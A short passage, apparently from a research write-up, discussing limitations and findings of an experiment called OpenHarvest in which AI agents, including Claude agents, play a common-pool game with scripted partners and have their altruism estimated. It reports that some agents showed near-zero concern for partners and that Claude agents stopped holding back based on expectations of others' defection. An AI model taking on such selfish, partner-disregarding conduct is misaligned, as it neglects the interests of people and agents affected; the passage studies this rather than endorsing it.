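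The scripted partners limit what this experiment can explain about OpenHarvest. An agent that knows its partner's rule does not have to guess whether the partner will defect, whereas the Claude agents stopped holding back because of what they expected the others to do. The three models are also similar in size, so the experiment cannot show whether preferences change as models become more capable.

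Low altruism did not always hurt the partner. In the common-pool game, taking too much lowered the return on an agent's own effort, so even a selfish agent had a reason to limit what it took. The partner often earned a substantial amount, even though the agent's estimated concern for it was nearly zero.
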